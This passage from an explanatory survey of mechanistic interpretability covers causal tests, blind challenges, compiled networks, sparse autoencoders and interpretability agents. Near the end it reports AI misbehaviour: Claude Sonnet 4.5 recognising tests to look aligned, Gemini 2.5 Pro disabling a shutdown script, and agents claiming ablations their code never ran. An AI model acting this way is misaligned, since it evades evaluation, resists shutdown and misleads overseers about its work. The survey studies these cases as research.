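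The researchers trained alignments for this absurd rule in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and the swaps had strong effects on sentences held back for testing. They then tried a more believable rule, carrying in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits sum to more than 9, so a person carries 1. If the model has a variable for the carry, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible maps.

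Three further checks suggested that it wasn't real:

- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Another part of the model might have compensated, so this isn't conclusive.
- Along one direction the map separated sums with a carry from sums without, and along a perpendicular direction it changed the answer. For a variable the model really uses, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the same direction did both.
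- The researchers could also train a map that made the "carry" change the answer by some amount other than 10, which no real carry would do.

The other studies of addition in this model also found numbers arranged on circles, which can produce a sum without a carry.

### Tests of published circuits

These problems concern what a network computes. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether researchers had correctly identified where it does so. They used three statistical tests:

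- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

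They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in networks whose weights came from a program, so the true circuit was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two programmed circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
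| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each reproduced the model's behaviour.

These tests are strict enough that a mostly correct circuit can fail them. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had picked the wrong components. Passing doesn't prove that a circuit is right either. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't show a clear difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

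### How far to trust a match

None of the matches counted so far relies on an alignment that researchers trained to produce the predicted outputs, so the most serious of these objections mostly don't apply to them. For the single step of gradient descent, the evidence was the weights themselves. In Othello-GPT, researchers found the directions for "mine" and "yours" with probes fitted to the board, and did not tune those directions to change the network's moves. A probe could in principle find a direction that affects the output by coincidence, but coincidence is very unlikely to produce the right legal moves on so many altered boards.

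The match for chess transformers is less secure because it depends on probes, and the base-digit networks show that a probe can recover quantities that the tested route doesn't pass on. It can still count as a match because the prediction was about what the network represents, but it doesn't show that the network uses the represented board to choose its moves.

A predicted procedure counts as a match when its steps passed tests that plausible rivals failed. Other algorithms might also pass, since nobody can list them all to rule them out. The match for the Clock meets this standard because Zhong and colleagues used measurements on which Clock and Pizza should differ.

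Neither the Alpaca study nor the base-digit study includes a recorded prediction. Both tested candidates that follow naturally from the task, so they count as "unanticipated with a natural candidate." The Alpaca candidate held. The base-digit candidate failed on the route that Darade and Thorat tested, and whether it holds at the output positions is unresolved.

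## Blind tests whose answer was withheld from the analysts

An incorrect explanation of a network's algorithm can pass causal tests, partly because nobody knows the correct one to compare it with. In a blind test, researchers train a network on a secret rule, or build an algorithm into its weights, and give it to analysts who don't know the secret. The researchers can then check the analysts' answer against the correct one, and the analysts can't use hindsight to improve it.

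### Two secret labelling rules

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged readers to work out the rules used to label the training data. He thought interpretability researchers too often chose tasks they already knew they could explain.

The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes, labeled 0 and 1. Casper gave a few hints, including that the rule fits in one sentence and that a certain picture of a handwritten "1" might help. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, looked at a layer of 200 neurons near the output. They found 48 neurons that respond to images like the hint picture, 31 that respond to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. The network labels an image 1 if either of the first two groups responds strongly, and 0 otherwise.

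They then tried out formulas for similarity and settled on

$$s=\sum_i x_i\Big(c_i-\frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the image and $c_i$ its brightness in the hint picture. Images with a middling $s$ get label 0 and the rest get label 1. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Under causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

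Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, later published the true rule. It adds up the differences in brightness between an image and the hint picture, $D=\sum_i|x_i-c_i|$, and gives label 1 if $D$ is small or large and 0 if it is medium. That looks like a different formula, but if every pixel of the hint picture is pure black (0) or pure white (1), then

$$D=\sum_i c_i-2s$$

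so both formulas rank the images identically, just in opposite directions. Handwritten digits have few grey pixels, so the solvers had essentially found the rule. The hint makes this less impressive than it could have been. One other person used it to find the rule just by trying inputs, without looking inside the network, and Casper regretted giving it.

### A rule that the transformer didn't learn

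The second network is a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs. The secret rule starts with $z=0$ and changes it in four steps:

1. If $x^2<200\sqrt{y}$, add 3.
2. If $y^2<600\sqrt{x}$, subtract 2.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If $y<133-x$ and $z<-3$, add 5.5.

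The label is 0 if $z$ ends up negative and 1 otherwise. For $x=30$ and $y=20$, step 2 subtracts 2 and step 3 subtracts 1, so $z=-3$ and the label is 0. At $y=21$ the first condition also holds, so $z=0$ and the label is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover any of this. In their follow-up post they describe a much cruder mechanism. The network gets 98.6% of all pairs right, and it still got 92.7% right when they fixed its attention at the average pattern. In that simplified version, the network looks up two learned numbers for $x$ and two for $y$, and outputs 1 only if both sums are high enough:

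$$a_1(x)+b_1(y)>\theta_1\quad\text{and}\quad a_2(x)+b_2(y)>\theta_2$$

The MLP layer computes the "and". Under causal scrubbing, the full network still got 94.1% of pairs right. The researchers concluded that it had memorised the shape of the labelled regions and filled in the gaps, so nobody could read the rule from its weights. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

Casper also took the result as evidence that networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, but one contrived rule is weak evidence for such a general claim. The rule mixes square roots with a remainder, and a small transformer can't easily compute either. The network did learn one irregular part of the rule well, the bars that come from step 3. Casper found this interesting and unexplained. A likely reason is that step 3 depends only on $x$, so the network can store the result for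 each of the 113 values instead of computing it.

Another analyst later proposed a different mechanism for the same network in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. If the labels are laid out in a grid with one row for each $x$, every row has a single label or changes label once or twice. On this account, neurons push the left part, the right part or the whole of a row towards one label. Four selected neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7% of the network's predictions. Attention also mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. With all eight heads fixed at their averages, the network's predictions matched the original ones 92.9% of the time, but leaving two heads free raised that to 98.9%.

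The second analysis wasn't blind, because this analyst had already seen the rule and used it to interpret the neurons. Casper found the case for it compelling too, even though the two accounts differ. The secret rule can't be used to choose between them because it describes the labels, not the mechanism.

Casper and colleagues then moved to larger image classifiers with planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries in the 2024 contest to rediscover the trojans. Finding a trigger doesn't require working out an algorithm.

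### A hash function built from neurons

Jane Street, a trading firm, went further and set every weight of a puzzle network by hand. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex solved it. The network outputs 0 for almost every short text. Its weights are all integers, so Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained it. It has 2,721 linear layers, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026).

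The end of the network was the easy part. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored targets. For a number $v$ and a target $t$ they compute

$$\max(0,v-t-1)-2\max(0,v-t)+\max(0,v-t+1)$$

which is 1 if $v=t$ and 0 for every other integer. The final neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if all 16 match. Alex still had to find out what the other layers did to the text.

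Alex first spent hours tracing connections by hand, without success. Alex then turned the whole network into a system of equations and inequalities, but the solver never finished, even after simplifications had cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000. A different kind of solver, for true-or-false variables, reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

Alex then reasoned about the designer's choices instead of the network. A good puzzle that resists brute force probably contains a function that is hard to run backwards, and the standard example is a hash function, which turns a text into a number of fixed length. The widths of the layers also repeated in 32 identical blocks, and Alex confirmed with ChatGPT that common hash functions work in 32 blocks. Alex ran several hash functions on the text given to the network and found that the output of one, MD5, matched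 the activations just before the final comparison.

After identifying the algorithm as MD5, Alex lost two more days to a false lead. The network deviates from MD5 on texts longer than 32 characters, which looked like an intended route to the solution but was the designers' mistake. Investigating it did help confirm that the network computes MD5, because Alex had to match groups of neurons to the algorithm's variables. The remaining task was to find a text with the stored hash. The designers had hinted at two English words, and a search found them with a larger word list after one of 10,000 words had proved too small. The words were "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

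*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a total running time of about 1.2 seconds. Its search began with phrases from Sutton's essay, and the first one was correct. That account alone gives little idea of how many plausible approaches had failed.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Puzzles like these take a long time to make, so researchers who want many networks with a known answer use a compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns each operation on a single position into an MLP layer and each operation that moves information between positions into an attention head. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

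One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position.

| Token | Mark | Fraction so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/2 |

Automatic methods do very well on such networks. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It recovered all 10 connections in this program's circuit and all 15 in a circuit that reverses a list, with no extra connections in either. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) perfectly separated the heads' true circuit components from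 the rest on four Tracr programs. The programmed circuits that Shi and colleagues tested also did well.

ACDC can still miss part of a mechanism. Suppose a neuron is active if either of two heads is active, and both are. Removing the first head changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second would then turn the neuron off, so ACDC keeps it and finds only half of the mechanism. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a naturally occurring example of this problem.

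Compiled networks are easier to reverse-engineer than trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension. A researcher can sometimes read off the variables directly. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. They add that these networks could be unfairly hard for a method that relies on regularities found only in trained networks.

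To make the networks more realistic, the researchers compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix and freezing everything else. The program for fractions still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's, even though the training penalised differences at every layer. The compiled version had stored each number's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed version apparently stored it as one number.

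For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, they swapped components' activations and required the network to respond as the program would. Components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the researchers had to penalise that separately.

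On 16 of these networks, ACDC found the circuits significantly better than an older method that had looked about equally good in earlier tests. Those tests relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may have been wrong. But the new networks have unusually small gradients, which may have handicapped gradient-based methods. The scores also measure only whether a method finds the right wiring, so a method can get a perfect score even if no one can say what the program does.

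### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, everybody knows the task but nobody planted an algorithm, so there is no answer key. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons:

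$$h_{t+1}=\max(0,\;W h_t+u\,x_t)$$

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a hand-built version that is always right. After the hand-built network reads both numbers, its two neurons hold $\max(0,x_1-x_0)$ and $\max(0,x_0-x_1)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $x_1-x_0$, which is positive exactly when $x_0$ is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same with less tidy weights, and it is wrong on about one in 13,000 sequences.

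In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others compare the latest number with the largest of the earlier ones, leaving out one particular number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, and it was 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the hand-built design.

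ARC's standard is stricter than that of most studies. An explanation has to predict the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as testing on random examples would with the same amount of computing. By Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's looser standard, the 432-parameter network might already count as half explained. Readers have since described more of it. One found that four of its neurons closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. These descriptions rest partly on observed activations, so they don't yet meet ARC's standard.

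Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar material each month, such as a network that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

### Recovering an answer and learning one

The hand-built and compiled networks can test only whether analysts recover an algorithm that is certainly there. To test whether training produces the algorithm people expected, researchers need networks that could have learned a different one.

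| Network | Source of the weights | What analysts recovered | Whether training adopted the intended answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casper's image classifier | Training on a secret rule | The rule, in a nearly equivalent form | Largely |
| Casper's transformer | Training on a secret rule | Two competing mechanisms, not the rule | No |
| Jane Street's network | Set by hand | MD5 and the hidden phrase | No training |
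| Tracr networks | Compiled | Complete circuits in small cases | No training |
| Compressed sorting network | Compiled, then one trained matrix | A changed encoding | Partly |
| InterpBench | Training that enforces a circuit | Circuits, with varying success | Enforced |
| AlgZoo | Ordinary training | Full explanations only for the smallest | None intended |

Only Casper's two networks test the second question cleanly, and they gave opposite results. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) adds some evidence by extracting programs from small trained transformers. When a network also handles inputs longer than those in training, the extracted program is often short and readable. However, the method looks only for RASP-like programs, and the tasks are formal ones that suit such programs.

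None of these cases adds a recorded prediction to the tally. Casper didn't predict that either network would learn its rule, so both count as unanticipated with a natural candidate. That candidate was right for the image network but wrong for the number-pair network. The AlgZoo networks also count as unanticipated. The tally excludes networks with hand-set or compiled weights and those that researchers trained to follow a given program.

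## Whether to start from hypotheses when studying future models

Analysts who attempted Casper's challenges could start by testing guesses about the secret rule or by finding out what the neurons did. Researchers who study language models have the same choice, but with far more neurons to examine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the field's methods the same way. In hypothesis-driven work, researchers propose a concept or an algorithm and look for the components that carry it out. In open-ended analysis, they split the network into parts and work out what each part does.

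### Starting from a candidate

Researchers who start with a candidate algorithm know which experiment to run and which result would count against it, as in the Alpaca study. An open-ended study can end with many observations that fit several algorithms about equally well.

Researchers also have more hypotheses to start from as they discover more mechanisms. Fourier features were a surprise when researchers found them in a one-layer network in 2022, and by 2024 they were a hypothesis about language models. Known mechanisms can also help engineers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer.

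But a known mechanism can be the wrong guess, as the 12-hour Clock was for how Llama adds months. Researchers who test only the algorithms they can think of will also miss unexpected ones.

### Looking before guessing

*Open Problems* treats that last risk as serious, because people and networks may represent the world differently. It cites a model about 1% the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next token better than people do, and networks that predict the structure of proteins, which people can't do at all. People and networks can also use different methods for tasks that both do well. Its examples include modular addition and some image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

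These examples show that networks sometimes work in unfamiliar ways, but not how often. A network can also use a concept that people easily understand once someone points it out, such as "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. A researcher who starts from hypotheses still has to name that concept in advance, which may be hard.

### How sparse autoencoders produce candidates

Looking at neurons one at a time works badly in language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

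$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

Suppose $x$ has two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first two directions, with entries of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an entry of 2. The entries add up to 2.8 with two directions and 2 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single direction.

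To find out what the direction means, researchers show a language model some texts that activate the direction strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer is a hypothesis, which they can test by having a language model label new texts for the concept and comparing the labels with the activations.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders' mixed results follow a pattern, in which the method has done poorly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. On 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using the autoencoder's features didn't outperform those using the original activations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting a model to write about a concept worked better than turning up the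 matching feature. The first result makes sense because the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information about the text than the activations themselves.

The successes came when researchers didn't already know which concept to look for. To find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them, one team trained an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful. That study concerns headlines rather than a network's algorithm, so the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more relevant here. Features from a similar tool led researchers to conclude that the model plans its rhymes, the opposite of what they recalled expecting.

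The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because prompting is a strong alternative when the concept is known, while few methods can list unknown concepts. Still, a team at Google DeepMind reached much the same view after working on sparse autoencoders for most of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports that it had predicted classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and that this prediction was mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for.

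A missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had left out a lot. A feature for words that begin with "e" may fail to respond to "elephant" because another feature already covers elephants. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat did. *Open Problems* describes all three limitations.

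### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Some researchers doubt that fully explaining a large model is a sensible goal, whether or not the work starts from hypotheses. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview.

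In the team's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed a hypothesis about only one representation rather than the model's whole algorithm.

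Sometimes researchers don't need to examine a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that judging every project by its performance on a task favours work that beats the baseline, whether or not it explains the model. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks too many already prefer it.

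In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding models. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

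The best reply comes from a commenter on Gao's essay. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer, and no person can hold that much detail. A reasonably robust answer is a more realistic goal, but backup heads and negative heads make even that hard to reach, and it is unclear how this goal differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter points to one difference. If developers use a warning sign inside models to choose which ones to keep, they also favour models that hide the sign, whereas a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

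Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare networks to the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress a model's weights, which can take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. They also list methods that disappointed. In one project, DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

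Their argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph but weaker against explaining one behaviour, as the 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama show. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Someone has to choose the trait first, so this work also starts from a hypothesis, but only about representations.

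### Training models with readable circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each, deleted as much of the model as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

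One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal. The complete circuit has nine connections.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A person might count the open brackets. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.15 and some invented inputs, this gives:

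| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause mistakes, and they did. Stray open brackets in an earlier comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability too, which is some evidence that those models use a similar method. The researchers hadn't proposed averaging beforehand, but finding it let them make a testable prediction about the model's behaviour.

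The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect to train a leading model this way. They hope to use sparse models to interpret ordinary ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

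*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### AI agents that propose and test explanations

If generating and testing hypotheses took little work, researchers would have less need to choose between the two strategies. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do both. They used 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose circuits follow known programs. Each agent received a circuit's location and some examples of inputs and outputs. It had to observe each of 163 components, propose a role for it and test the proposal by intervening, with up to three attempts per component. It then had to describe what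 the whole circuit does.

| Model behind the agent | Correct role category | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five role categories would have scored 44%, so the other columns are more informative. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They had more trouble writing code that ran and designing a test that covered the whole hypothesis.

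Khan and colleagues also removed one stage at a time. Removing the initial observations lowered accuracy on the task by 2 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and removing the tests lowered it by 1 to 14. Looking first and testing afterwards both helped, at least on circuits that came from programs people had written.

The agents' results varied more on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, often because it described a component that only reflected the answer as one that produced it.

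Agents can also appear to discover what they already know. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuit analyses from published work. Its explanations often agreed with the human ones. But Claude could list the attention heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit from memory, and for another task it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. An agent that chose its own experiments also did no better overall than a model asked once to interpret a fixed set of results.

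Evidence that agents find mechanisms people had missed is still thin, though the agent in that study did correct some human labels. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that agents found language-specific and safety-relevant features.

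*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that draws hypotheses from a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. The paper reports new behaviours, and the mechanisms behind them, in four case studies. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that tools for reading activations have not yet given agents clear gains over studying behaviour alone.

### Practices that would improve the record

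A few projects have collected predictions in advance, including *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* and Redwood's test of induction heads. Researchers doing open-ended work can also make predictions, even if they may not have any at first, by exploring one network, writing down their explanation, and testing it on another network or on new prompts.

The DeepMind team recommends a similar but looser approach, in which researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then test their work on an objective task. This guards against endless exploration but not against hindsight, because researchers can choose the task after seeing their results.

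Agents could help researchers record predictions in advance with almost no extra work. Before each test, the agents that Khan and colleagues built write down which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. If researchers saved these plans with dates, they would have a record of predictions that includes the failures. The memory check by Haklay and colleagues suggests that researchers could also ask a model to guess the algorithm in a network that nobody had analysed when the model was trained, and compare the guess with what they later find. Repeating this over many networks would measure how predictable learned algorithms are without relying on anyone's memory of what they expected.

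Testing rival hypotheses is more common, as with Alpaca, the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and the three schemes for following shuffles. Haklay and colleagues had their agent list three to five hypotheses at every step. One model's hypotheses may all miss the same possibilities, so people or other models should add their own.

Failures are the hardest part of the record to recover. Google DeepMind published its wrong prediction about sparse autoencoders, and Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. Reviewers also have reason to check the code. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan says some agents claimed to have run ablations that their code didn't contain. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, reruns the experiments, checks whether the agent followed its plan, and tests whether the findings extend to new cases.
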